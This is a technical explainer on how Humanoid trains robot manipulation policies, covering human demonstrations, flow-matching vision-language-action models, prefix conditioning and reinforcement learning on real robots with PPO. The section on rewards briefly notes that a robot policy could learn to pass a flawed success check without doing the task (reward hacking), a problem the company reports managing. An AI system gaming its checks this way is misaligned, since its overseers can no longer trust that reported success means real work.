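These times depend on what each team counted as walking. PPO met the standard in *SafeGuard ASF* in 30 to 45 minutes, but it failed to reach Bohlinger and Peters' stricter target for following speed commands within an hour. More demanding methods still take much longer. In *HybridMimic* (2026), training the Booster T1 on a walking task took 15 hours with one method and 22 with another, using part of a data-centre GPU.

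Humanoid's training was therefore slow by the standards of late 2025. Its achievement was getting a newly built robot to walk so soon, whereas the G1 and T1 were existing products. Shorter training also helps with new robots, because with 15-minute runs engineers can correct the simulator and retrain the policy several times in an afternoon.

### Why handling objects takes longer

Walking always involves the same body and, usually, a fairly hard floor. Once a simulator models these well, the robot can practise for months of simulated time in a few hours. Handling involves a new object with every task. When the fingers close, a paper bag folds, a bottle slides and a steel ring catches on the one next to it. Somebody has to model all of this before the robot can practise in simulation.

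Bjelonic and colleagues' robots walked without cameras, using only 48 numbers as observations. A policy for picking up a bottle also needs camera images, because the robot has to find the bottle first.

Rewards are also harder to provide. A simulator can score walking speed and balance at every moment, so a slightly better step earns a slightly better score. Packing a bottle into a bag succeeds only after a long series of correct movements, and a robot moving at random would almost never complete them all. Engineers can reward progress along the way, such as moving the hand closer to the bottle, but they have to design new rewards for different tasks.

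*OmniContact* (2026) describes training a G1 in simulation to carry a box, push a suitcase and move a ball. Training took about 36 hours on four gaming GPUs, nearly 600 times the GPU time that Seo and colleagues, using the same type of GPU, needed to train walking. In the real-world demonstrations, a motion-capture system followed trackers attached to the object and to the robot's pelvis, so the robot didn't have to find the object by sight. Attaching trackers would be impractical for a bin full of loose parts.

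A walking policy is also easier to reuse than one for handling objects. Once Alpha Bipedal can walk, the same policy can take it to a shelf, a table or a door, but learning to pick up a bottle doesn't teach it to sort steel rings. Humanoid acknowledges that VLAs can't yet perform arbitrary new behaviours without further training. It finds that moving an object already in the hand takes very little data, while picking one up can take a lot. To collect that data, the company starts by having people show the robot what to do.

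## How a handling skill is taught from human demonstrations

In *machine feeding*, one of Humanoid's industrial tasks, a robot takes steel rings from a bin and loads them onto a conveyor. Before the robot can improve by practising, it needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Humanoid gets that policy by training a VLA to copy human demonstrations.

### Recording the demonstrations

In teleoperation, the operator moves the robot's own arms, so every recording contains movements that the robot can make, filmed by the robot's own cameras. But each hour of data requires a robot, a control rig and a skilled operator. According to *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which tests a cheaper method, the AgiBot World project used 100 two-armed humanoids in a purpose-built 4,000-square-metre facility to record 2,976 hours of data. In *Circuit training*, Ruwitch (2026) reported that people in China, which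 has made humanoids an economic priority, spend hours repeating the same movements to produce such data.

The cheaper method records demonstrations without a robot. In *Universal Manipulation Interface* (UMI), Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave people a hand-held 3D-printed gripper with a GoPro camera on it. The parts cost $371. The robot has the same fingers and a camera in the same position, so the training images look almost identical to the ones the robot's camera captures later. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the video and the camera's motion sensors, with an average error of about 6 mm. The robot then learns to follow that path.

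Chi and colleagues compared how many demonstrations one person could record in 15 minutes. For placing a cup on a saucer, the gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperation with a desktop 3D controller and about half as fast as bare hands. Teleoperation produced no successful demonstrations of tossing objects into bins. *Humanoid Manipulation Interface* (2026) reports a similar threefold gain for humanoids, which comes partly from not having to manage the robot's balance during recording.

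A person holding a gripper can also make movements that the robot's arm can't, so Chi and colleagues filter out recordings the robot couldn't follow. Many developers still add some teleoperated data before deployment. *HiFi-UMI* tested whether this is necessary, using a device that tracks the hand to within 3 mm. It trained three models on either hand-held or teleoperated demonstrations and ran 960 attempts on a real robot. The success rates differed by at most about three percentage points, which could be chance.

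Humanoid considers hand-held devices promising and takes them into account when designing its robots. Its System 1 already outputs target poses for the hands, so a recorded gripper path needs little conversion. However, the company used teleoperation to train the starting policies for its June tests.

Each recording also needs to be labeled with an instruction, such as "pick a ring from the bin". Humanoid has built tools for collecting, selecting and labeling the data, and for training and testing the policy. It wants people without an engineering degree to be able to use them.

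### Inside the vision-language-action model

A VLA has two main parts. The *backbone*, which is the vision-language model that developers start with, processes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's current posture. The *action head* uses the backbone's output to produce movements.

Physical Intelligence's *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the backbone and 300 million in the action head. In February, Humanoid also had a model with 3 billion parameters, which took about 34 milliseconds to make a prediction on an H100, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip. Predictions probably take longer on the smaller computers inside the robots. The model may have changed since February, as Humanoid said in March that it was adopting Nvidia's open GR00T N1.7, according to Robotics 24/7's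 *NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026).

Fine-tuning adapts this general model to a task such as picking rings, but it can damage what the backbone has already learned. Physical Intelligence found that attaching a new action head and training everything together made robots worse at following instructions. In one example, a robot told to put a spoon in a dish container picked up a piece of rubbish instead. The company fixed this by stopping the action head's training signal from changing the backbone, and training the backbone separately on a simplified version of the movements. On a table-clearing task, the new model needed 7.5 times fewer training steps than the company's earlier one.

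An *autoregressive* action head produces a movement piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a sentence, while a flow-matching head produces the whole movement together. Physical Intelligence's autoregressive model took twice as long to clear the table as its flow-matching one. Humanoid supports both. In February, it was focusing on autoregressive heads for reinforcement learning because language-model developers had already built the tools. By June, it had made reinforcement learning work with flow matching too.

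### How flow matching produces a movement

People do the same task in different ways. One operator may reach around the left side of an obstacle and another around the right. A network trained to output the single motion closest to both would tend to average them and send the arm into the obstacle.

*Flow matching* avoids this by starting with random numbers and turning them, step by step, into one plausible movement. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so the model can produce a movement to the left or to the right without averaging the two. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on images.

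During training, the computer takes a recorded movement *A* and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

*x* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture *x* and has to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are:

*L*(θ) = E ‖*v*(*x*, *o*, τ; θ) − (*A* − ε)‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
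| *A* | The recorded action chunk, written as a list of numbers |
| ε | A list of random numbers of the same length |
| τ | The position between noise (0) and the recorded movement (1) |
| *x* | The mixture at that position |
| *o* | The observation: camera images, instruction and robot posture |
| θ | The network's parameters |
| *v* | The direction and distance that the network predicts |
| *A* − ε | The correct direction and distance |
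| ‖…‖² | The squared size of the error |
| E | The average over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ |

For example, one number might be how far the hand should move to the right. If the recorded answer is 10 cm and the noise is 2 cm, the mixture at τ = 0.25 is 4 cm, and the correct prediction is 10 − 2 = 8 cm.

When the robot is working, there is no recorded answer, so the head starts with new noise and takes several small steps in the direction the network predicts. With five steps and a constant prediction of 8 cm, each step adds 1.6 cm, taking the number from 2 to 3.6, 5.2, 6.8, 8.4 and 10. In practice, the network makes a new prediction at every step, and the head changes all the numbers in the chunk together. If each target used seven numbers per hand (three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper opening), a 60-target chunk for two hands would contain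 840 numbers.

### Joining one chunk to the next

A Humanoid robot normally switches to a new two-second chunk every 200 milliseconds, after six targets. That is 30 targets a second, though Humanoid also gives 60 as the normal rate for the ring-picking policy and doesn't explain the difference. At 30 a second, the arm goes through about one target during a 34-millisecond prediction and three during a 100-millisecond delay. Because the arm keeps moving, the new chunk is based on a slightly outdated view.

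The new chunk may also follow a different plan from the previous one. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm that is about to pass above an obstacle when a new chunk directs it below. Switching between the two chunks would jerk the arm, and averaging them could steer it towards the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that this can happen even when both chunks are valid. The jerk can also put the arm in a position or at a speed that never occurred in the demonstrations, making the next prediction less reliable.

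Humanoid uses *prefix conditioning* so that the robot can keep moving while the network predicts the next chunk. Pausing between chunks would slow the robot down and change the timing it learned from people. If a prediction takes 100 milliseconds, the robot will carry out three more targets from the old chunk before the new one is ready. The software gives the network those three targets, the *prefix*, as an extra input. The network reproduces them at the start of the new chunk and continues from there. When the new chunk is ready, the robot skips those three targets and starts at the fourth.

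Engineers use the beginning of a recorded movement as the prefix and train the model to continue it smoothly by copying the rest of the recording. They vary the prefix length so that one model can handle different delays.

Black, Galliker and Levine's own solution, *inpainting*, is named after filling in the missing part of a picture and doesn't require retraining. As the noise turns into a movement, the software repeatedly adjusts the new chunk towards the old one. The adjustment is strongest for the targets that the robot will certainly carry out and gets weaker for later ones, so the robot can still react to new images.

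Inpainting was tested against other methods on six tasks, including lighting a candle and folding laundry, in 480 attempts across all the methods. It worked just as well with an extra 200 milliseconds of delay, while the robot became slower when it stopped between chunks. Averaging the chunks shook the robot so badly at the longer delays that its protective stop triggered. Humanoid rejected inpainting because it increased the model's prediction time from 76 to 97 milliseconds and doesn't work with autoregressive heads.

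*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later took an approach much closer to Humanoid's, teaching the model during training to continue from a prefix. The average delay was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for inpainting, and the robot made espresso and built cardboard boxes about equally well with both. The new method handled long delays better in simulation, but it ignores the part of the old plan that comes after the fixed prefix. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) addresses this by letting that later part influence the new plan, though less strongly than the prefix does.

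Humanoid hasn't published a comparison of its method with these alternatives. Its method works with any action head, but the network has to learn to copy the prefix. Black, Ren and colleagues instead supply the prefix directly and train only the continuation. The copying in Humanoid's method later broke down during reinforcement learning, and the company had to add a separate training term to preserve it.

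### Testing the policy and correcting it

A policy can copy the recordings accurately and still fail on the robot, because small mistakes lead to bigger ones. If the hand stops 2 cm too far to the left, the camera image no longer matches any demonstration, and the next movement may be worse.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that makes a mistake with probability *p* at each step in familiar situations can make up to *T*²*p* mistakes over *T* steps. With 100 steps and a 0.1% chance of a mistake, that is up to 10 mistakes. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 0.1. The *T*²*p* figure is the worst case, and a policy that can recover from mistakes does better.

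Their solution is *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a first policy and let it run. A person then provides the correct action for each situation it reached, including those it reached by mistake. The engineers add these corrections to the original demonstrations, retrain the policy on the combined data and repeat the process. If the person can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps, the upper limit on mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task rather than to the square of that length. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the person's job as deciding whether they agree with each action and, if not, what the policy should have done instead.

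On a real robot, an operator can take over just before a failure. If the policy keeps pulling at a ring stuck under another one, the operator can move the top ring aside and pick up the one below. The next version of the policy can learn from that correction. Humanoid records teleoperation and the robot's own runs in the same system, so it can easily combine corrections with earlier demonstrations. It can also train the policy on the robot's own successful attempts.

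Corrections are harder to collect with a hand-held gripper because no robot is present to make the mistakes. *HIL-UMI* (2026) deals with this by checking the current policy against demonstrations as people record them. The software detects situations unfamiliar to the policy, and the next round of training concentrates on them.

Each round takes operators and engineers time. In The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026), Cannon said that a new skill used to take months, including data collection and tuning.

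### Behavior gluing and sport mode

Humanoid uses two techniques to get more out of its demonstrations. The first, *behavior gluing*, combines separately recorded parts of a task into one skill with one instruction. If operators always recorded the whole machine-feeding task, they would spend much of their time on the easy part, moving the ring to the conveyor. With behavior gluing, they can record hundreds of picks and only a few transfers. System 2 could also run the two parts as separate skills, but Humanoid considers that unnecessarily complicated.

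The second technique, *sport mode*, makes the robot faster than the person who taught it. In the simplest version, the robot carries out the predicted targets at a higher rate. This works for movements through empty space, but the wheeled robot's gripper usually closes at its maximum speed already. Suppose the gripper takes 0.5 seconds to close, and the arm starts to lift 0.6 seconds after it begins closing. At 2.6 times the speed, the arm would start to lift after 0.23 seconds, when the gripper is less than half closed.

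Humanoid therefore speeds up the recordings before training but leaves delicate parts, such as grasping, at their original speed. It compared three machine-feeding policies trained from the same demonstrations: one run at normal speed, one played back 2.6 times faster, and one with the same speedup applied to the recordings. Faster playback made the arm miss more grasps. Speeding up the recordings reduced the success rate much less and gave higher throughput.

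Engineers still have to decide which parts of a movement they can safely speed up. By June, Humanoid was calling this approach a heuristic that fails if the movement is sped up too much, and had started using reinforcement learning to adapt the policy while raising the speed in stages.

### What copying can't teach

Even with these techniques, a policy depends heavily on the speed and quality of its demonstrations. In Chi and colleagues' cup test, teleoperation was less than a sixth as fast as bare hands, although better controls than their desktop device would narrow the gap. A policy that copied those recordings perfectly would still be far too slow for a factory.

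Behavior cloning also gives the policy little information about the consequences of failure. A successful demonstration shows a good grip on the ring, but not that squeezing harder could damage the gripper or that dropping the ring would be worse than picking it up slowly. DAgger helps by adding examples of recovery, but training still only rewards similarity to the person's action, so a small difference that causes a dropped ring may count less than a large difference that does no harm.

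Another problem is *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is still off. A network trained on the same images with the dashboard covered drives better.

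They also report an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But when it drove by itself, it covered only about half the distance that the other policy did, with nearly twice as many collisions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form of this problem, in which a policy relies too much on its previous action. Prefix conditioning could carry a similar risk, since it also gives the network its own recent movements as an input. A policy might continue those movements even when the camera images show that it should change them.

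Humanoid's operators may see the scene from a different angle than the policy does and remember things that it can't. For example, an operator might avoid a ring because they remember that it was stuck. If that ring was also in shadow, the policy could learn to avoid shadows, which would work well until the lighting changed. Standard tests on held-out recordings may miss this problem because the stuck ring could be in shadow there too.

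de Haan and colleagues found the real causes by asking an expert about selected situations, or by trying different policies and comparing their results. The first approach needed far fewer questions than DAgger. Humanoid relies on the second idea in a broader form, since reinforcement learning lowers the reward of a policy whose shortcut makes it fail.

### New skills without demonstrations, or within hours

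In February, Humanoid set a goal of letting trainers create robust new behaviors in hours from a small number of demonstrations. It chose this more modest goal because it considered *zero-shot* generalization, or performing new behaviors without further training, out of reach for now.

Research from 2026 suggests that the company was right about zero-shot generalization, although developers have made some progress in reducing the data needed. *HiFi-UMI* describes another model, RDT2, that learned from more than 10,000 hours of hand-held demonstrations and could control unfamiliar robots on simple tasks. Its developers still added data from the specific robot to get performance good enough for deployment. Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes mainly measured how well the robot handled new surroundings, not new behaviors.

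*HiFi-UMI*'s results are more directly relevant to new tasks. Early training on 4,000 hours of varied demonstrations reduced the error in predicted movements by 41% on ten tasks that weren't in the data. In later training on specific tasks, a model with this early training needed a quarter as many demonstrations to match one without it. The benefit depended more on whether the early data included similar physical interactions than on whether it included the same objects. A robot that has learned to insert pegs might therefore need few demonstrations to insert plugs, but more to fold a bag.

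Creating a first version of a skill in hours is plausible. In one of Chi and colleagues' tests, three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 12 person-hours, or about four hours if they worked at the same time. Humanoid's post-training also takes several hours, according to Oitzman. But the policy trained on the cup demonstrations succeeded in only 72% of attempts in new places, far below the 99.9% Humanoid wants. Confirming a 99.9% success rate would take about two days of nonstop testing at the Erlangen pace, even if the policy needed no corrections.

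Humanoid's June results don't show that it has met the goal of teaching a skill in hours, either. The policies trained from demonstrations succeeded in about 80% of attempts at handing over bottles and lifting totes, and several days of practice then improved them. Humanoid reported the practice time, but not how many demonstrations it had recorded beforehand or how long the recording took.

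## How trial and error on real robots improves a skill

KinetIQ Ascend starts from a policy that has learned a task but isn't reliable enough for a factory, such as one that hands over a bottle correctly in four attempts out of five. Real robots then attempt the task thousands of times, and after each batch a server adjusts the policy to make successful movements more likely.

Trial and error works only if the policy already succeeds occasionally. If it never picks up a ring, every attempt scores the same and training can't tell which actions to reinforce. Humanoid's method most closely resembles the one that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed in *π_RL* and tested on 40 simulated tasks, among others. They needed at least one demonstration of each task to get occasional successes. After that, practice can replace many further demonstrations, at least in simulation. A model trained on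 one demonstration of each of the 40 tasks succeeded in 77% of attempts, and practice raised this to 98%. Without practice, the same model reached 97% after training on the full set of about 1,700 demonstrations.

Trial and error doesn't seem to produce new skills. When Chen and colleagues trained models on 45 tasks and tested them on five others, success on the new tasks went up and down without clearly improving. Humanoid uses trial and error to refine skills the robot already has. Demonstrations only need to cover the right ways of doing a task, and trial and error then strengthens the ones that work and suppresses the rest.

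### The training loop

The robot downloads the current policy from the server to its onboard computer and attempts the task. It then sends back a record of the sensor readings, the movements the policy produced and the reward that followed. The server uses these records to update the policy, the robot downloads the new version, and the cycle repeats around the clock. In about a tenth of the attempts, the robot runs a frozen copy of the starting policy as a baseline.

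Simulated robots can connect to the server just as real ones do. Each additional robot increases the number of attempts per hour, and one training run can combine simulated and real attempts. Humanoid wants to explore this further because it could reduce the time each skill takes on real robots.

The robots practise with the same onboard computers that customers' robots will use. A data-centre chip would be faster, but the same policy can produce slightly different movements on different hardware.

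### Why handling practice takes place on hardware

A simulator can provide far more attempts than any fleet of robots, but Humanoid finds it hard to model objects and contact accurately for many different tasks. Chen and colleagues had this problem with a pick-and-place policy they trained in a photorealistic simulation of a real robot arm's workspace. On the real arm, the policy trained only on demonstrations failed completely, and the one also trained in simulation succeeded in 40% of attempts.

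The researchers ran the trial and error in simulation because they considered their method too inefficient for real robots. Their published settings imply about 256,000 simulated attempts for one group of ten tasks, or 25,600 per task. At 20 seconds per attempt, a single real robot would need about six days per task. Humanoid's runs took three to five days, which is not far from that, so the method may have been closer to practical than the researchers thought. The comparison is rough, since their model learned the ten tasks together and Humanoid's policies started with different success rates.

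Humanoid also wants its robots to keep learning after delivery, and it can run the same training loop at a customer's site.

Humanoid still uses simulation heavily to develop the training method, because experiments there are quick and cheap. In its digital twins of real workstations, policies now routinely reach 100% success. The company has published reward curves for one task practised both in simulation and on hardware. The curves rise at a similar pace over the range the real run covered, which suggests that a method that works in simulation will probably work on the robot too. They are weaker evidence that the real robot will also reach 100%, because the real run had not reached that level.

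### A reward for success, with a penalty for mistakes

The reward has two parts:

*R* = *r*(success) + α *r*(error)

The first part depends only on whether the robot completed the task, such as picking up a ring. The second is a penalty, weighted by α, for a mistake the robot can recover from, such as a missed grasp. Humanoid hasn't published the value of α.

This is much simpler than the rewards for walking, which score speed, posture and foot movements at every moment. Humanoid avoids such detailed rewards for handling objects because each task would need its own and policies often find unexpected ways to exploit them. Some would also require information that only a simulator has, such as an object's exact location. In a simulated picking task, Chen and colleagues added one term, a reward of 0.1 for holding the object, partly to discourage the policy from throwing it towards the target.

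Even a simple reward requires a reliable way to detect success. In the ring task, Humanoid applied reinforcement learning only to picking, the hardest part and one that software can score automatically. The company hasn't explained how the software recognises a successful pick. If the check had a flaw, the policy could learn to pass it without picking up a ring. Humanoid lists this problem, known as *reward hacking*, among those it has had to manage systematically because it trains around the clock.

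The reward contains no term for speed. Humanoid instead relies on *discounting*, which multiplies a future reward by the discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for each decision the robot makes before receiving it. The company hasn't published its γ, so the table uses 0.99 for illustration, the value in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It also assumes five decisions a second and a reward of 1 for success.

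| Time until success | Decisions | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 25 | 0.78 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 0.61 |
| 20 seconds | 100 | 0.37 |
| Never | – | 0 |

A robot that succeeds sooner therefore earns more reward, even without a separate reward for speed. The discount factor also determines how much reliability the policy will give up for speed. Suppose a careful movement takes 10 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while a hasty one takes 5 seconds and succeeds 70% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the careful movement earns slightly more on average, 0.57 against 0.54. With γ = 0.98, the hasty one earns more, 0.42 against 0.35. A company aiming for 99.9% success therefore has to choose the discount factor carefully.

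Chen and colleagues found that practice made a policy faster in simulation. Its attempts were much longer than the motion planner's demonstrations at first, but became about as short during training. The researchers attributed this partly to discounting and partly to the policy getting better at recovering from mistakes.

### Why a flow-matching policy has no easy action probability

PPO, which also trains many walking robots, must compare a movement's probability before and after an update. These probabilities are easy to get from an autoregressive model, because it assigns a probability to every piece of the movement it produces.

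In a flow-matching model, the starting random numbers completely determine the movement. To find the probability of that movement, a computer would have to calculate how much the model's steps spread out or squeeze together nearby starting points. This takes a lot of computation, and Chen and colleagues note that it is inaccurate when the model uses only a few steps, as it does on robots.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem for image generators by adding a little fresh noise at each step. Training a model this way to follow prompts about the number, colour and position of objects raised its score on a standard test from 63% to 95%. The noise also makes the model try more variations, which reinforcement learning needs to discover better ones.

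In the notation of the earlier flow-matching formula, where τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (a finished movement), one noisy step is:

*x*(next) = *x* + [*v* − σ²*n* / (2(1 − τ))]δ + σ√δ *z*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* | The unfinished movement |
| *v* | The direction the network predicts |
| δ | The size of the step, such as 0.2 if there are five steps |
| *z* | Fresh random noise |
| σ | The strength of the fresh noise |
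| *n* | The network's estimate of the original noise, *x* − τ*v* |

Without σ, this is the ordinary step, *x* + *v*δ. The term with *n* removes some of the old noise to offset the new noise, so the model still produces the same overall range of movements. The correction is exact only for very small steps. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the starting policy succeeded in 63% of noisy attempts with eight steps but only 9% with one.

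With the noise added, the result of a step follows a bell curve, and its probability is easy to calculate. Suppose one number in the chunk is how far the hand should move to the right, and the network's next step would take it from 5.2 to 6.8 cm. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and this time the number lands on 7.3. If the attempt goes well, training might shift the centre of the bell curve from 6.8 to 7.0 cm. That would make 7.3 more probable by a factor of:

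ρ = exp[(0.5² − 0.3²) / (2 × 0.5²)] = 1.38

Here 0.5 and 0.3 are the distances from 7.3 to the old and new centres. The bell curve gives a probability density, not a probability, but PPO needs only the ratio. For a whole movement, the computer multiplies the ratios for all the numbers in it. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the same approach for another VLA, counts only the targets that the robot carries out, five of the 50 in each chunk, with seven numbers per target.

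Chen and colleagues adapted the technique to robots and called it *Flow-SDE*, after the stochastic differential equation, which describes a path with continuous random disturbances. They treat each step as a small decision within the robot's larger decision about how to move. They add noise at only one randomly chosen step per chunk, which made training twice as fast as adding it at every step. Humanoid does the same but never adds noise at the last step, because noise there would make the arm jitter.

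Adding more noise during practice makes a policy fail more often at first but can help it improve more. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated tests, the starting policy succeeded in 65% of attempts without noise, 62% with a little noise and 47% with four times as much. After 100 rounds of training, the policy that had practised with a little noise reached 73%, while the one that had practised with more reached 98%. On a real robot, each extra failure takes time and may damage something. Humanoid uses as much noise as it can without noticeably worsening the policy.

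Some methods avoid calculating probabilities. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses one called flow policy optimization. According to *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it replaces the probability ratio with a comparison of flow-matching losses. These losses measure how well the old and new policies predict the same movement. Humanoid tested several published methods extensively in simulation and found that they fell short on its tasks, but it hasn't published the full comparison.

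### How PPO updates the policy

PPO adjusts the policy to maximize this quantity:

E[min(ρ*D*, clip(ρ, 1 − *c*, 1 + *c*)*D*)]

E is the average over the recorded movements, and ρ is the probability ratio from the example above. *D* is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the movement turned out than expected. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*. Chen and colleagues set *c* to 0.2, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

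If the movement to 7.3 cm had a positive advantage, PPO would shift the centre of the bell curve towards it. After a shift of only about 1 mm, the ratio would pass 1.2. Shifting further would no longer increase the quantity, so this movement would stop changing the policy. If the movement had a negative advantage, the quantity would similarly stop increasing once the ratio fell below 0.8. Successful movements therefore change the policy gradually, over many batches.

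PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the discounted reward from the robot's current situation, and these predictions are used to calculate the advantage. Suppose the critic predicts 0.70 as the fingers approach a ring and 0.85 once they hold it. With γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the advantage of that decision is 0.99 × 0.85 − 0.70, or about 0.14. If the ring slips and the prediction falls to 0.55, the advantage is about −0.16. Training can then make the poor grasp less likely, even if the robot recovers and the attempt succeeds. PPO also includes later changes in prediction, but gives them less weight. With Chen and colleagues' settings, a change ten decisions later counts about half as much.

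Flow-GRPO needs no critic because it compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts from the same starting point. This is practical for images, where a model can generate many from the same prompt, but not for real robots, because nobody can put a bin of rings back in exactly the same arrangement. Flow-GRPO also gives every decision in an attempt the same score, so a good grasp gets a low score if the handover that follows is clumsy.

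In simulated tests by Chen and colleagues, PPO with a critic reached 98% with one model, while the group method reached 92%. On the longest tasks, the results were 93% and 78%. Humanoid also found Flow-GRPO inefficient, and thinks this was partly because it lacks a critic. The company found it fairly easy to train an accurate critic for handling tasks.

Chen and colleagues combined the policy and the critic in one network to save memory. In one set of tests, the policy got worse before it got better. They attributed this to the critic's inaccurate predictions while it was still learning. Humanoid keeps the two networks completely separate but starts both from the policy trained on demonstrations, so the critic can interpret camera images from the start.

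Humanoid's full training loss adds three terms:

*L* = *L*(clip) + λ₁*L*(value) + λ₂*L*(prefix)

The first term is the PPO quantity with its sign reversed, because training minimizes a loss. The second measures the critic's errors. The third keeps the policy copying the movements already under way, and Humanoid added it after practice went wrong without it. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the second and third terms.

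### An idle arm that drifted away

The policy learned from demonstrations to begin each new chunk by copying the prefix, the movements already under way. The robot skips the copied part, so copying errors don't affect the reward. Humanoid found that, without anything to preserve the copying, the policy gradually became less accurate at it, and sometimes joined chunks less smoothly when that earned more reward in the short run.

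Small errors then built up because each chunk supplies the prefix for the next one. Suppose every chunk moves the idle left arm a tenth of a millimetre away from where the prefix would put it. At five chunks a second, the arm would be 1.5 cm out of place after 10 attempts of 3 seconds each, with no resets in between. The right arm could still be picking up bottles normally, so the reward would barely change.

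As the prefixes became less like the demonstrations, the predictions got worse. Joints not used for the task, such as those in the idle arm or torso, drifted first. The robot then started to oscillate, and eventually training broke down.

Humanoid fixed this with the prefix term, which penalizes the policy when its chunk doesn't begin with the given prefix. The term is the ordinary flow-matching loss applied only to the prefix. It covers chunks from both successful and failed attempts, because the policy should always copy the prefix. In Humanoid's published comparison, the arm drifted in a run without the term, and the copying error was largest where the drift was worst. The run with the term remained stable.

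Black and colleagues' version of prefix conditioning has no copying step that could fail, but their experiments used only demonstrations. Reinforcement learning could still make the continuation less smooth, because a simple success reward doesn't measure smoothness.

### Rounding errors between the robot and the server

The robot's onboard computer and the server's data-centre chips use the same parameters, but they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same movement. Humanoid calls this difference the *sampler-trainer gap*.

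One cause is rounding. *Bfloat16*, a compact number format that makes AI models faster, stores only two or three significant digits. The next value it can store after 1 is about 1.008. If a computer adds 0.003 to 1 twice, the result rounds back to 1 each time. If it first adds the two small numbers and then adds 1, the result rounds to 1.008. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so their results can differ, and a neural network performs billions of such calculations. Humanoid also optimizes the robot's software for speed, which makes the differences larger.

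Tiny differences matter because PPO depends on the ratio of two probabilities. In the example with the hand, suppose the two computers centre their bell curves 0.05 mm apart. That changes the probability of landing at 7.3 cm by about 1%. If the robot carries out six targets of 14 numbers each, the ratio combines 84 such differences. Random errors would partly cancel, but together they would still typically change the ratio by around 9%, nearly half of the 20% change that PPO allows.

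Humanoid could narrow the gap further by running identical software on both computers, but it wants the robots to practise with their production software. Instead, the server replaces the probabilities the robot reports with ones it calculates using the copy of the policy it is about to update. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, as it should before the policy has changed.

Humanoid compared three training runs. The first used float32 on both sides, which is more precise than bfloat16 but too slow for normal use. The second used bfloat16 with the robot's reported probabilities and learned more slowly than the first. The third used bfloat16 with recalculated probabilities and closely matched the first.

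Recalculating the probabilities may not be enough in longer runs. Humanoid cites *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) for the method, but in that paper it didn't prevent failure when a language model was trained on mathematics problems. The reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 updates, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after about 1,665. A run that used the reported probabilities also failed, though its reward levelled off at about 0.4. A run with no numerical differences stayed at around 0.93.

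*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates two ratios that help explain this. The *update ratio* measures how much training has changed the policy, and the *mismatch ratio* measures the difference between the two computers' versions of the policy before training changes it. Recalculation gives the correct update ratio but leaves out the mismatch ratio, even though the actions came from the other computer's slightly different version of the policy.

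Multiplying by the mismatch ratio would correct for this in principle, but a few very large values can make training unstable. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the ratio, which gave the best average results of the methods they compared on three language models. All three were *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parts for each calculation. Tiny rounding errors can change which parts they use, so the mismatch tends to be worse than in ordinary models.

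Humanoid hasn't reported using such a correction. It monitors the difference between the reported and recalculated probabilities and adjusts the robot's software to keep that difference small. The company also hasn't reported a collapse with recalculation, but its published robot runs lasted only a few days.

Training can create a similar problem even on a single computer. GR00T N1.5, an Nvidia model for humanoids, uses *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it relies less on any one part. Chen and colleagues found that dropout also changed the probabilities at random and made reinforcement learning unstable, so they removed it from the part of the model that produces movements.

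### Raising the speed in steps

Discounting favours faster movements, but the policy has to try them before it can learn from the reward. The noise in flow matching produces only small variations. It might lead the robot to grasp a ring a few millimetres further to the left, but it is unlikely to speed up a whole sequence of reaching, grasping and lifting.

Humanoid therefore combines practice with faster playback, the simplest version of sport mode. It measures the speed in frames per second (FPS), where each frame is one target. The robot misses more grasps at first, but the policy then learns through practice to adjust its timing.

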